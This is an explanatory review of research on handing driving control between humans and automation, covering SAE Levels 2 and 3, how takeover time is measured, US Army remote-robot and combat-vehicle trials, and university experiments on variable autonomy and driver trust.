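# Shared driving control between humans and machines: what the experiments found about handoffs

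## What a handoff consists of and how it is tested

A handoff is a transfer of driving control between human and machine, in either direction. Handoffs happen wherever a vehicle can drive itself for only part of a journey. Maggi, Romano and colleagues name two causes, which are that the vehicle leaves the conditions its automation can handle or that the automation malfunctions. Some handoffs are therefore planned, such as one for a motorway exit expected ten minutes in advance, and others are not, such as when a sensor fails in a bend. The driver has to be ready for both.

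Armies have their own reason to study handoffs, because a soldier who is driving must watch for threats as well as reach the destination safely. Alban, Cosenzo and colleagues, in *Robotics Collaboration Army Technology Objective Capstone Soldier Experiment*, a report on US Army work, use the term "secure mobility" for crossing terrain as the mission requires while staying aware of the area around the vehicle. Both jobs compete for the driver's eyes and attention. In an earlier comparison of two-person and three-person crews, which they cite, an operator who scanned the surroundings while driving had a higher mental workload than one who only commanded the vehicle. Automation could free the soldier to scan, but the soldier would then be looking at something else when the automation failed and they had to take the wheel. Researchers use the term "non-driving task" for anything the driver does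 while the automation drives, whether that is a soldier searching for roadside bombs or a commuter watching a film.

### Trading control and sharing it

In traded control, either the human or the machine drives at any moment, and control switches between them. In shared control, both influence the steering or speed at the same time. The engineers Sheridan and Verplank drew this distinction in 1978, and *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) still builds on it.

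Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the vehicle in front, is an everyday example of traded control. It sets the speed while it is on, and the driver controls the speed again after braking. Lane-keeping assistance that nudges the steering wheel while the driver's hands stay on it is an everyday example of shared control. More exactly, it is haptic shared control, in which the driver and the system both apply force to the wheel and each can sense and resist the other's force. De Winter and colleagues point out that a driver can use both systems together, trading control of the speed while sharing control of the steering.

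The military examples are similar. An Army field trial at Fort Bliss, Texas, used traded control. A robot vehicle drove itself until a soldier switched it to teleoperation (driving from a distance through cameras and hand controls) to get around an obstacle. In *A Workload Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Scheme for Semi-Autonomous Driving*, Luo, Weng and colleagues (2020) built a shared-control system for a simulated HMMWV, the Army's light truck. The human and the automation each applied a turning force to the steering wheel, and the sum set the steering angle. The human also watched for targets as a second task. A human who wanted to steer differently from the machine could push harder, and felt the machine push back.

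Only traded control has a handoff in the strict sense, a moment when one party stops driving and the other starts. The labels in the literature don't reliably show which arrangement a study tested. De Winter and colleagues complain that even specialists use "shared control" for any set-up in which the automation is imperfect and the human matters. Luo and colleagues class ordinary supervised automation as "supervisory shared control", but they describe control as passing entirely from one party to the other, which makes it traded control by the definition above.

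### What the human must do at Levels 2 and 3

Regulators and carmakers use a scale published by the engineering body SAE International. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, by the expected roles of the human and the system. Handoff research mainly concerns two of these levels.

At Level 2 the system steers and controls the speed, but the human is still the driver, "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering", according to the chart in SAE International's *SAE Update* (2022). The human must supervise constantly and step in as needed. At Level 3, or conditional automation, the human is not driving while the system is on and may stop watching the road, but must drive when the system requests it.

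These are expected roles, not descriptions of behaviour, so a driver who neglects the road with cruise control on still counts as the driver on this scale. The level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can offer several levels. The scale leaves out momentary help, such as emergency braking or a brief lane-keeping nudge, so it does not correspond exactly to the distinction between trading and sharing control.

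For a handoff, the practical difference between Levels 2 and 3 is that the human must notice trouble at Level 2, while the system must detect it at Level 3. The Level 3 system must then issue a takeover request, the signal for the human to resume driving. According to SAE International (2021), the system can keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. This does not specify an exact number, and much of the research is an attempt to find one. If nobody responds, the vehicle may perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre, in which it slows down, stops or pulls over on its own. Level 3 does not guarantee that it can do this safely everywhere. For example, a system that can pull onto a clear shoulder may not have that option on a road without one.

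Cars with Level 3 remain rare, and carmakers' plans for them differ. Ford sells a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but not their eyes off the road, and both Ford and General Motors plan to offer "eyes-off" driving in 2028, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Ford to offer its first eyes-off driver-assistance system in 2028* (2026). Germany's early adopters are pulling back. BMW is discontinuing its Level 3 system in this year's new 7 Series, and Mercedes-Benz is expected to drop its own from two facelifted models, according to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026). In China, by contrast, the industry ministry has approved two Level 3 models for limited public use in parts of Beijing and Chongqing, according to China Daily's *L3 autonomous driving takes to city streets* (2026). Volkswagen has begun tests in Hefei and aims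 to start deliveries in 2027, according to Lambert's *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (2026). Because so few people own these cars, researchers have had little chance to observe ordinary owners taking over from them.

### One handoff from start to finish

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 120 km/h on a motorway while its driver reads. A broken-down lorry blocks the lane ahead, and the automation cannot deal with it.

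First the system detects its limit. It issues the takeover request, perhaps as a chime and a flashing symbol, and may begin to slow down. The driver looks up from the page to the road and moves her hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedals. She works out what is wrong, chooses what to do, and makes her first deliberate input, a turn of the wheel or a press on the brake. At the end she is past the lorry and driving steadily in a lane again. The steps overlap in practice, since her hands can reach the wheel before she has seen the lorry.

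Three quantities sit on this line. Takeover time runs from the request to the first deliberate steering or braking input. The time budget runs from the request until the vehicle reaches the hazard, or whatever other limit its automation has, assuming that it keeps its speed and its lane. The takeover buffer is what remains of the budget once the driver has acted. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, put the relation as a sum:

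Time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

Experimenters have often used a time budget of 7 seconds. At 120 km/h, the request then comes about 233 metres before the lorry. If the driver first brakes or steers after 3 seconds, she has a buffer of 4 seconds, or about 133 metres, in which to finish the manoeuvre. A driver who needs 8 seconds has no buffer. Liang and colleagues point out that experimenters can calculate the buffer afterwards by subtraction, but a car on the road must set its margin before it issues the request, based on a prediction of how long that driver will take.

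Takeover time ends well before the handoff does. Van Dintel, Petermeijer and colleagues note in *Transitioning back from sae-l3 autonomy comparing traded and shared control* that traded control switches authority abruptly, and that drivers in earlier studies needed more time to stabilise the vehicle after resuming control. Researchers judge the quality of this last stretch by measures such as how far the car wandered in its lane or the minimum time to collision. Time to collision is the number of seconds before the car would hit an obstacle if both held their speed, and the minimum is the lowest value it reached.

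### Where researchers stop the clock

Nearly all studies start timing at the request, but they differ on when to stop. Cao, Zhou and colleagues, in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, reviewed 71 papers and counted which moments each had timed. The main ones are listed below in the order they occur in a handoff; some papers timed more than one.

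| Moment timed from the takeover request | Papers |
|---|---|
| Eyes leave the non-driving task | 3 |
| Eyes settle on the road | 6 |
| Hand on the wheel or foot on the pedal | 14 |
| Driver switches the automation off | 30 |
| Driver begins the first manoeuvre | 25 |
| Driver completes a lane change | 3 |

Researchers have used "takeover time" for several of these intervals. The international standard ISO 21959 ends it at "the start of manual driving", a phrase that Liang and colleagues found researchers read in two ways. Some end the measurement when the driver is physically ready, which may mean having hands on the wheel or pressing the button that activates manual driving. Others end it at the driver's first conscious input, most often a steering angle beyond 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed beyond 10 per cent of its travel. Liang and colleagues used the second definition and excluded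 studies that used any other.

If the driver who was reading touches the wheel after 1.5 seconds, she presses the button at 2 seconds and the steering angle passes 2 degrees at 3 seconds, three laboratories could report takeover times of 1.5, 2 and 3 seconds for the same drive.

Adding a second or so to the shorter figures will not correct for this, because the end points respond differently to circumstances. Liang and colleagues cite two studies in which the time to reach physical readiness hardly changed from one takeover scenario to another, probably because reaching for the wheel is close to a reflex. A researcher who stops timing when the hands reach the wheel could therefore conclude that a harder traffic situation does not slow the driver, while a colleague who waits for the first real steering movement finds a delay.

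Even among researchers who wait for an input, the thresholds vary. Cao and colleagues list ten, with steering angles from 0.25 to 10 degrees and brake positions from 0.036 to 10 per cent. A driver may turn the wheel a quarter of a degree just by putting a hand on it. Ten degrees is a large movement at motorway speed, so a driver who steers gently and early may reach it late or never.

### What the driver knows at the moment of taking over

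A driver can hold the wheel and still have little idea of what is happening. She lacks situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley divided into three levels: perceiving what is around the vehicle, understanding it, and projecting what will happen next. De Winter and colleagues illustrate the levels with a parked sports car. The driver sees that its front wheel is turned (perception), realises that it may pull out (comprehension) and expects to have to brake (projection).

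Experimenters measure a driver's situation awareness in several ways. In a simulator, they can freeze the scene partway through and question the driver about it. In a real vehicle, which can't be frozen, they ask questions during the drive or track the driver's eyes. At Fort Bliss, the soldiers answered questions over the radio about once a minute. A question about the robot's current heading tested perception, one about the direction in which they had last left their route tested comprehension, and one asking them to estimate the time to the next checkpoint tested projection.

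Each method has a weakness. A freeze interrupts the task under study. Questions during the drive add to drivers' workload and may prompt them to look at things they would otherwise have ignored. An eye tracker records where the eyes pointed, but people can look straight at a hazard without noticing it. Questionnaires in which drivers rate their own awareness are easy to administer, but Alban and colleagues suspected that the soldiers in their study had not understood the scale.

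In traded control, drivers must also know whether they or the automation is driving, which De Winter and colleagues call mode awareness. A driver who lets go of the wheel, wrongly believing the automation is on, has made a mode error, even if she has read the traffic well.

### Where the experiments take place

Most of what follows comes from driving simulators. In a fixed simulator, the driver sits at real or mock controls in front of screens, and nothing moves. The experimenter can safely stage the same near-crash for every participant, so fixed simulators are good for comparing one warning or distraction with another. However, drivers don't feel the forces of braking and cornering, and they are in no actual danger. A moving simulator also involves no danger, but it tilts and shifts the cabin to imitate some of those forces. This should matter most for the later steps of a handoff, when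 drivers steer and brake partly by feel, and less for how soon they look up.

On a test track, the car and the forces are real, and the experimenter still controls the hazard. But there is little or no surrounding traffic, and participants know they are in a test and may well be waiting for something to happen.

Researchers can study everyday driving on public roads, but they cannot responsibly stage emergencies there, so road studies mostly record routine handoffs. In work with a Massachusetts Institute of Technology consortium on Level 2 cars, described in *SAE Update*, drivers initiated the vast majority of transfers from system to human. Simulator studies typically start with a request from the machine, so the two kinds of evidence often concern different events. Liang and colleagues warn that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. They compared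 cases from four manufacturers with cases from the published literature, but the two sets will also have differed in their drivers and situations, so the simulator alone may not explain the gap.

Remotely driven robots are a test setting specific to the military. The terrain and the machine are real, and researchers can let a soldier fail because nobody is aboard. But the operator sees the route through a camera and cannot feel the robot move. The robot can also stand still during the switch, which removes the deadline that makes a motorway handoff dangerous. The Fort Bliss trial also had no takeover requests, so soldiers had to spot for themselves the obstacles that the robot's sensors would miss. The trial's "time required to intervene" measures how long a soldier kept control before giving it back, so it isn't comparable to a takeover time from a car.

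## What switching cost soldiers who drove a robot vehicle remotely

In 2008 the US Army measured the effects of handoffs in a vehicle with nobody aboard. The trial at Fort Bliss, which Alban and colleagues call the Capstone experiment, ended a four-year research programme on the control of ground robots. Thirteen soldiers took part, all male tank drivers aged 20 to 31.

Each soldier sat at a workstation in the back of a modified Stryker, an armoured vehicle, while a safety driver drove it across the range. The soldier controlled a smaller four-wheeled robot, the Experimental Unmanned Vehicle, and could follow it only through its camera and on a map. The course followed about 3.3 km of desert tracks between overgrown dunes, and the robot went no faster than 16 km/h.

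The experimenters laid out the course so that the robot could not finish it alone. The ten planned manoeuvres included a slalom between traffic cones 15 metres apart. The cones were too low for the robot's laser sensor to detect, and the planned route ran straight through them, so the robot would hit them unless the soldier intervened. It could detect and avoid the taller barrels by itself. Soldiers also had to leave the route for reconnaissance, drive to a designated area, read a sign and return. The experimenters told them to drive as fast as possible while staying close to the route.

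Every soldier drove six missions, two in each of three modes. The experimenters told the soldiers which mode to use, so the trial tested how well they carried out a switch, not how well they judged when to switch.

### Three ways past a traffic cone

In the first mode, the soldier drove the robot remotely the whole way, with no handoffs. The soldier steered with a joystick and used separate controls to accelerate and brake.

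In the second mode, the robot followed its planned route until the soldier saw an obstacle that he had to deal with himself. He stopped the robot, released it from autonomous driving and switched to teleoperation. He then drove it past the obstacle and repeated the steps in reverse order to give control back.

The third mode used a driving aid called the steerable waypoint, designed to remove the stop. A robot driving itself steers towards a distant point on its route. When the soldier switched on the aid, it replaced that point with a nearer one that he could move, shown on the screen as a green cone over the camera picture. He could set it 20 to 60 metres ahead. If he swung it to the left, the robot tried to turn left. The autonomous driving system stayed on throughout and chose the exact path to the point, avoiding any obstacles it could detect. Alban and colleagues compare the waypoint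 to a "carrot on a stick". The aid was a loose kind of shared control, but not a haptic one.

### Where the extra seven minutes went

Soldiers completed missions fastest with teleoperation. Missions took 42 per cent longer when soldiers switched between autonomy and teleoperation, and 47 per cent longer in the waypoint mode. Alban and colleagues found no reliable difference in mission time between the two autonomous modes.

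| Average result | Teleoperation throughout | Autonomy, with teleoperation at obstacles | Autonomy, with waypoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission time | 1,004 s | 1,426 s | 1,471 s |
| Time to pass an obstacle | 19.6 s | 26.4 s | 30.8 s |
| Of which standing still | 0.02 s | 2.78 s | 0.73 s |
| Time in a reconnaissance area | 184 s | 226 s | 259 s |
| Of which standing still | 3.0 s | 27.3 s | 10.3 s |
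| Distance from the ideal path at obstacles | 1.21 m | 1.21 m | 2.25 m |

(One sentence in the original claims that the robot halted for less time at obstacles with the waypoint than under teleoperation. The figures beside it show the opposite.)

Stopping to switch control accounted for only a small part of the seven minutes that the soldiers lost compared with teleoperation. If a mission contained ten obstacles and one reconnaissance, the robot stood still for about 28 extra seconds at obstacles and 24 in the reconnaissance area, a total of 52 of the 421 seconds lost. Adding the slower driving in those places brings the total to about 111 seconds. The remaining 310 seconds, nearly three-quarters of the loss, must have built up on the stretches in between, where the robot did much of the driving itself. The soldiers also listed faster travel among the strengths of teleoperation.

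This estimate is rough because Alban and colleagues don't report how many reconnaissance stops each mission had or how many interventions occurred, although they list the number of interventions among their measures. Readers therefore can't calculate how much time each switch added. But unless the missions had far more stops than this estimate assumes, most of the delay came from the vehicle driving itself slowly.

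The slowness of the autonomy also reduced how much manual driving it saved. Soldiers who could switch to teleoperation drove by hand for 53 per cent of the mission, which Alban and colleagues treat as a cut of about 45 per cent in the work of driving. But because the missions were longer, time at the joystick fell by only about a quarter, from about 1,004 seconds to about 757.

### Why the waypoint shortened halts and still annoyed the soldiers

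The waypoint reduced the halts, as its developers had hoped. The robot stopped at an obstacle for less than a second on average, compared with nearly three seconds when soldiers switched to teleoperation, and the halts in reconnaissance areas fell by more than half.

The soldiers lost that time, and more, once the robot was moving. Excluding halts, an average obstacle took 30.1 seconds with the waypoint, 23.6 seconds when the soldier had switched to teleoperation, and 19.6 seconds when he had been teleoperating all along. With the waypoint, the robot also strayed nearly twice as far from the ideal path as it did under teleoperation. The experimenters had defined that path by having an expert teleoperate the robot, which may have favoured teleoperation slightly, but the soldiers also preferred teleoperation. They gave it nine out of ten, the autonomy seven and the waypoint four. All thirteen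 would have used teleoperation in the field, and four would have used the waypoint if it were improved first. They also found the waypoint more frustrating and thought they had performed worse with it.

Some soldiers described "fighting the bot". They complained that it did not respond and seemed to stop more often to "think". The complaint about stopping is odd because the robot stood still for longer when they switched to teleoperation. Soldiers may have expected the halt when they stopped the robot themselves to take over, but seen its hesitation as disobedience when they were trying to steer.

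Alban and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to misunderstanding. They think the soldiers treated the waypoint as a joystick, when it was meant to set a destination and leave the route to the machine. This explanation has some merit, but the soldiers' ratings of the aid suggest that they found the idea simple enough and the result unhelpful. Of the five qualities they rated, ease of learning scored highest, at 75 per cent of the possible points, and support for the driving task scored lowest, at 54 per cent.

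Two features of the design would have frustrated even a well-trained operator. One is that the autonomy stayed on and was designed to avoid obstacles, even when the soldier wanted to drive over them. Soldiers sometimes wanted to do this because they knew the vehicle could manage it or because going around would expose it to view.

The other is the distances involved, which Alban and colleagues do not discuss. The nearest possible waypoint was 20 metres ahead, but the slalom cones were 15 metres apart. A soldier weaving between them therefore had to set a waypoint beyond the next cone and leave the path to a machine that could not detect the cone. With a joystick, he could steer round it.

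The soldiers wanted to switch between autonomy and teleoperation without stopping the robot or working through several steps, and they thought this would make the waypoint unnecessary. They also wanted a wider view, a camera they could turn and zoom, and a yoke in place of the joystick.

### What the soldiers knew while the robot drove

Autonomy was supposed to free the soldiers' attention, and they believed it did. All of them said they would use it in the field because it would let them search for roadside bombs and attend to other parts of the mission. They did not think one person could do those jobs properly while teleoperating the robot.

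The results from the radio questions were less encouraging. The three modes did not differ reliably on questions that tested perception and comprehension. On projection questions, soldiers took 12.8 seconds to answer with the waypoint, reliably longer than the 11.3 seconds under teleoperation and the 8.8 seconds when they could switch to teleoperation. Accuracy on these questions was 0.79 under teleoperation and just under 0.7 in the two autonomous modes, although a gap of that size could be chance.

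Alban and colleagues explain that a soldier who is steering takes in the robot's position as he goes, while one who has been looking elsewhere must search the display for it. This is plausible, but the questions were mostly about the robot, so the answers could not show whether soldiers with their hands free had become better at spotting threats, which was the reason for freeing their hands.

*Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (2025) found a similar trade-off. Operators worked more efficiently and had a lower workload when the robot made the switches, but they had better situation awareness when they made the switches themselves.

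### Taking over without a stop

When the Army ran its trial, there was already a robot that could switch between human and machine control without stopping. *Shared Understanding for Collaborative Control* (Bruemmer, Few and colleagues, 2005) describes experiments at Idaho National Laboratory with robots that offered four modes, from full manual control to full autonomy. The experiments compared the two middle modes. In "safe mode" the person drove, and the robot slowed down or stopped to prevent a collision. In "shared mode" the robot drove, but it yielded temporarily whenever the person moved the joystick. Despite its name, shared mode is closer to traded control, because the robot gave way to the person's commands instead of blending them with its own.

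People did better when they let the robot drive, in shared mode, than they did in safe mode. In the first experiment, 107 visitors to a science exhibition each had 60 seconds to find up to five objects in an indoor arena that they could see only through the robot. They found an average of 2.87 objects in shared mode, compared with 2.35 in safe mode. In a later experiment, 20 teams of six, mostly school pupils, had to find three mannequins in a maze. Two members drove, two read the map and two worked the camera. Teams in shared mode needed an average of 467 seconds, compared with 641 in safe mode, and made about a third fewer navigation errors.

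This is the reverse of the result at Fort Bliss, where people who drove by hand finished first. The smoother handoff may have helped, but the experiments can't confirm it because each participant used only one mode, and Bruemmer and colleagues did not time the moments when somebody took over by pushing the joystick. The opposite results could also reflect differences in the drivers and settings. The exhibition visitors were 14 on average, had no chance to practise, and steered through a cramped indoor space, while the Fort Bliss participants were tank drivers on a desert track.

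The University of Birmingham's experiments come closer to testing the switch itself. In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019) had 12 people search part of a university building with a small wheeled robot. The operators looked for hazard signs and for stuffed animals that represented disaster victims. Each time the robot left a search area, they also had to sketch on a floor plan what they had found. They could drive the robot by hand with a joypad, or click on a destination on a map and let it drive itself. A button on the joypad let them switch between the two without stopping.

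Each person did the search both by teleoperation alone and with the freedom to switch, in an order that varied from person to person. The search took an average of 366 seconds by teleoperation alone and 328 seconds with switching, about a tenth less, even though the operators switched nine times per run. They also rated their workload lower with switching, at 26 points instead of 39 on a standard questionnaire.

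So switching doesn't have to make a mission slower. Operators could benefit from it in this building because the robot and the operator each had weaknesses. A person drove better in some places, since a box missing from the robot's map narrowed one doorway and shiny surfaces interfered with its laser. The robot could keep driving while the operator was busy sketching. At Fort Bliss, by contrast, switching to autonomy usually meant switching to the slower driver.

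The Birmingham work also suggests that switching by button takes little time. In an earlier simulated version with 16 people, some operators switched often and others rarely, and those who switched often in one condition did so in another. Chiou and colleagues found no link between how often people switched and how well they performed. With so few people they could have missed a weak link, but if each switch had added several seconds, the frequent switchers should have been visibly slower.

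### When the software can take control as well

The Birmingham team also tried letting software make some of the switches. It compared the robot's speed towards its destination with the speed that an ideal planner would have chosen, assuming a clear path and perfect sensors. The difference between the two, *e*, was the error at that moment. To ignore brief hesitations, the software kept a running average, *E*:

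new *E* = 0.06 × *e* + 0.94 × previous *E*

A robot that should be moving but is standing still has the maximum error, 0.1 metres per second. At that error, *E* takes 20 readings in a row to rise from zero past 0.07, the level at which operators in earlier trials had tended to switch. Chiou and colleagues' first version changed the driver whenever *E* crossed that threshold, which happened far too often. The final version replaced the threshold with overlapping grades of small, medium and large error. It also let the operator keep driving while the robot was reversing, since an operator who backs up is probably getting out of a corner.

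In the simulated arena, people finished in 374 seconds when both they and the software could switch control, against 419 seconds when only they could. But the same people had done the slower runs seven months earlier, so they may have improved with practice. Chiou, Talha and Stolkin (2023), in *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems*, later gave the two arrangements to separate groups of ten people and found that the groups navigated equally well. Practice therefore probably explains much of the earlier gain.

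In the real building the advantage disappeared. When the software could switch too, the average time was 350 seconds, which was not reliably different from teleoperation or from switching by the operator alone. The operator and the software got into a "conflict for control". For example, an operator would drive up to a hazard sign to read it. The software detected only that the robot had stopped making progress towards its destination, so it switched to autonomy, and the operator switched back. Runs in this condition averaged 15 switches, of which the software made between three and four.

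The more often the software stepped in, the longer the run took. Chiou and colleagues point out that the interruptions may have slowed people down, or the software may have stepped in more for people who were already struggling.

The Idaho researchers had run into the same problem. In a preliminary experiment, their robot would start to free itself whenever it got stuck, and video recordings showed operators fighting it for control. They changed the software so that the robot asked for permission first. Another of their experiments suggests that people resist less when they can see what the robot detects. In that experiment, 64 museum visitors drove in safe mode with a joystick that vibrated if they kept pushing in a direction the robot had blocked. The joystick vibrated an average of 14.3 times per run for the half who watched video from the robot's camera, and 11 times for the half who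 saw a three-dimensional map that the robot had built from its sensor data.

The Capstone team had developed a similar display of the robot's internal map and a coloured indicator of how difficult the robot's path was. The team had room in the trial for only one new driving aid, and chose the waypoint.

Birmingham researchers have continued studying when a switch is needed. In *Robot triage and variable autonomy for Human-Robot teaming*, Ramesh (2025) looks for ways to detect and measure a robot's declining performance while it works, so that an operator can step in and change its level of autonomy.

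### Training, habit and time to spare

The soldiers at Fort Bliss had half a day of training, in a classroom and in the vehicle. Alban and colleagues call this a major reason for the poor results with the new technology, and say soldiers would normally spend several weeks learning such a system. The Birmingham study of learning supports the idea that short training can limit performance. Its 20 participants trained until they could complete an obstacle course without a collision, which took 20 to 25 minutes, and then did the same mission five times. They were still improving when they finished, after about an hour and a quarter.

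More training, however, would probably have helped the soldiers with every mode. Chiou, Talha and Stolkin cite an experiment in which people who drove a robot purely by teleoperation were still improving after an hour of practice. It is unknown how much of the gap at Fort Bliss more practice would have closed, and it would not have made the autonomy itself drive faster.

The soldiers' trade may also have mattered. Alban and colleagues suspected that tank drivers were slow to trust a machine that drove for them because the Army trains them to be in direct control of their vehicle at all times. In *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (2025), one of 16 university staff and students also never used the robot's autonomy, explaining that she had "zero trust in any robot system". But participants in the Birmingham study of learning preferred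 autonomy to teleoperation for getting around. Because all 13 Capstone drivers came from the same trade, the experiment cannot show whether they drove by hand out of habit or because they rightly judged the autonomy to be slow. A fairer comparison would give both modes the same top speed, as the 2025 experiment did.

The biggest difference between the desert robot and a car is that the robot could wait. It stood still for 2.8 seconds at an average obstacle. In that time a car at 120 km/h travels about 93 metres, and its driver cannot safely stop in the lane to think. The Capstone experiment measured the delay caused by a clumsy switch when there was no deadline, so its times cannot be applied to a motorway. But the soldiers had trouble with a control that left them unsure how the machine would respond, and drivers may too, since a deadline gives them even less time to find out.

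### The robotic combat vehicle trial of 2020

In the summer of 2020, at Fort Carson in Colorado, the Army held the first in a series of soldier experiments with robotic combat vehicles. Crews inside modified armoured vehicles drove armed robots and fired their weapons at targets. The trial showed whether soldiers would let a newer system drive, but it did not isolate how much switching control hurt performance.

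*Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports that soldiers did many tasks by hand even after substantial training. On a scale from 1 to 7, the operators who drove the robot rated its autonomous capability 1.4 on average, and the gunners rated it 2.0. The gunners had never used the autonomous driving, and Brewer and colleagues suspect that they picked up their opinion from the operators. Longer training, which Alban and colleagues had recommended as a way to build trust, was evidently not enough on its own. The equipment was at an early stage and had technical faults. For safety, the robots could drive themselves only at limited speed, so a soldier in a hurry had the same reason to drive by hand as the soldiers at Fort Bliss.

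The crews still did their job under manual control. Three of the four robot crews scored at least 600 of a possible 700 points in the gunnery exercises, and the least experienced crew scored lower. But the crews were wary of the cameras and displays that showed them what was around the robot. Operators rated their trust in these at 26 out of 100, and gunners at 51. Faults in the displays probably contributed to the low ratings.

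The operators lacked some of the information that a driver normally gets through the seat. According to AFCEA's *Manned-Unmanned Teaming Passes Experimental Muster*, which reports a press briefing on the same trial, soldiers driving a Humvee can tell when it is sinking into sand or tilting far enough to roll over, but soldiers driving the robot could not. One sergeant wanted to be able to see downwards on slopes. Crews also wanted to hear the robot, in case its noise gave away its position. The general in charge was enthusiastic about the map that showed crews where they and their robots were, though a map of positions does not show whether a wheel is sinking.

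Soldiers at Fort Bliss worried that the robot, when driving itself, did not treat water as an obstacle. Twelve years later, an Army engineering director told reporters that no sensor could yet tell a shallow puddle from one eight feet deep. An operator who lets such a robot drive itself has to notice the water through a camera and take over before the robot reaches it.

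## How people decide when to hand over control

At Fort Bliss, the experimenters decided how the soldiers would drive each mission. In a later series of simulator experiments by the US Army Research Laboratory, participants could switch the automation on or off at any moment. Drivers with that choice can leave the automation on where they would have driven better themselves (over-reliance), or take over where the automation would have done better (under-reliance).

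An observer cannot identify over-reliance or under-reliance just by watching the driver switch control. If a driver takes over before a bend, the observer needs to know how well the driver and the automation each steer through bends, and how serious a mistake there would be. For example, the Fort Carson crews' preference for manual control, which Brewer and colleagues reported, may not have been under-reliance, since their robots' speed was limited in autonomous mode. The Army Research Laboratory designed its simulation to compare the human with the automation on each stretch of road.

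### A convoy drive with an optional autopilot

The participant followed a lead vehicle around a two-lane circuit with other traffic. Each drive covered one and a half laps and took about 18 minutes. The participant had to hold the lane, keep a safe distance and avoid collisions, while simulated gusts of wind pushed the vehicle sideways and the lead vehicle changed speed.

A pedestrian appeared at the roadside about every seven seconds, so a drive contained about 150 pedestrians. Of these, 15 per cent, or about 23, stepped into the vehicle's path. The participant responded by pressing a button on a game controller, which removed the pedestrian from the road.

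The automation could hold the lane and the speed but could not avoid collisions, so a participant who switched it on no longer had to steer but still had to avoid the pedestrians. A foot switch beside the accelerator turned the automation on and off, and pressing the brake or accelerator also turned it off. The vehicle kept moving during the handoff, unlike the robot at Fort Bliss.

Participants started each drive with 500 points and lost some for every error. They lost the most for hitting a pedestrian and the least for straying from the lane or the correct following distance. The experimenters converted the remaining points into money.

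The course also had 19 zones of roughly equal length, each with its own feature, such as an S-bend or a straight. People generally handled S-bends better than the automation, which was better on straights. In some zones, the penalty for a lane error or a distance error went up, and a display showed the participant which. The best choice of driver could therefore change between zones.

### How the advice system chose a driver

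Every participant first drove without automation so that the advice system could measure how well they drove. The researchers already knew how well the automation drove. In later drives, the system used both records to estimate how likely the person and the automation each were to succeed in the current zone. It showed its advice as a ball on the screen, which moved towards an "A" and turned blue if the automation should drive, or towards an "M" and turned red if the person should. Participants could ignore the advice.

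A second version also took into account what an error would cost in that zone. A simplified example with invented figures shows why this matters. Suppose that in a certain S-bend, the person strays from the lane 10 per cent of the time and gets the following distance wrong 30 per cent of the time. The automation strays from the lane 40 per cent of the time and gets the distance wrong 10 per cent of the time. If either error costs one point, the expected losses are:

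Person: (0.10 × 1) + (0.30 × 1) = 0.40 points

Automation: (0.40 × 1) + (0.10 × 1) = 0.50 points

The person should drive. If the penalty for a distance error is three points instead, the person's expected loss rises to 1.00 and the automation's to 0.70, so the automation should drive, even though neither's driving ability has changed.

A third version used sensors to record the participant's brain activity, skin conductance, and eye movements. Software combined these with information about the road to estimate how likely the participant was to switch the automation on or off at that moment. It added this estimate to the probabilities of success from the first version, so the third version did not consider the consequences of errors.

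In earlier work, the laboratory had predicted such switches with almost 70 per cent accuracy. That figure is hard to interpret because switches were rare, and software that never predicted one would also be right most of the time. The numbers of correctly predicted switches and false alarms matter more. Switches were also too rare to provide enough data to train the software on each participant, so the researchers trained it on data from 15 people in a previous study, and it could not capture differences between individuals.

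### Results from the first five participants

The laboratory planned to test 18 people but published results for only five. Those results show no statistically reliable differences between the arrangements in points lost, trust in the display or workload.

The averages leaned the way the researchers had hoped. Participants seemed to lose fewer points with the automation than when they drove entirely by hand. They seemed to trust the display most when it used their body signals, and to find the work easier with any kind of advice.

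Even these hints have other possible explanations. The drive without automation always came first, so participants may have improved through practice. They may also have trusted the body-signal version because its advice matched what they already intended to do. If the software predicted that a participant was about to take over and moved the ball towards "M", the advice would have matched her intention whether or not it was good.

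The preliminary results also don't include how often participants followed the advice, or whether they did better when they followed it. Without those figures, the results can't show whether the system improved anyone's decisions. The researchers suspected that a visual display was a poor choice, because people tend to ignore visual information over time. The system gave the body signals a fixed weight, and the researchers wanted it to adjust that weight.

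An earlier experiment at an Army vehicle research centre in Michigan included all of these arrangements except the one with body signals. Metcalfe and colleagues described the nearly identical equipment and methods in 2017. Researchers pursued this line of work to find measures that would reveal a change in a driver's trust during the drive.

### How far trust explains the choice

A simple explanation for both errors is that drivers leave the automation on too long when they trust it too much and take over needlessly when they trust it too little. Researchers call trust "calibrated" when it matches what the automation can do.

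Gremillion, Metcalfe and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of trust in autonomy for convoy operations*, studied trust in an earlier version of the leader-follower task. Participants could switch on lane keeping and cruise control, which worked better in some drives than in others. Their trust fell over time when the automation was poorer, but when it was better, their use of it declined less and in some cases their trust rose. People seem to have learned from experience which automation to trust.

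Gremillion and colleagues found that features of the course had a large influence on when people used the automation. A driver who switches it off before every bend and on again afterwards may have a stable and accurate view that it is good on straights and bad in bends; she probably doesn't lose and regain trust each time. Her general level of trust would then be a poor predictor of when she will switch.

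The study also risks circular reasoning because it inferred trust from people's behaviour. If the only evidence that a driver distrusts the automation is that she switched it off, distrust cannot explain why she did. Testing the explanation requires a separate measure of trust.

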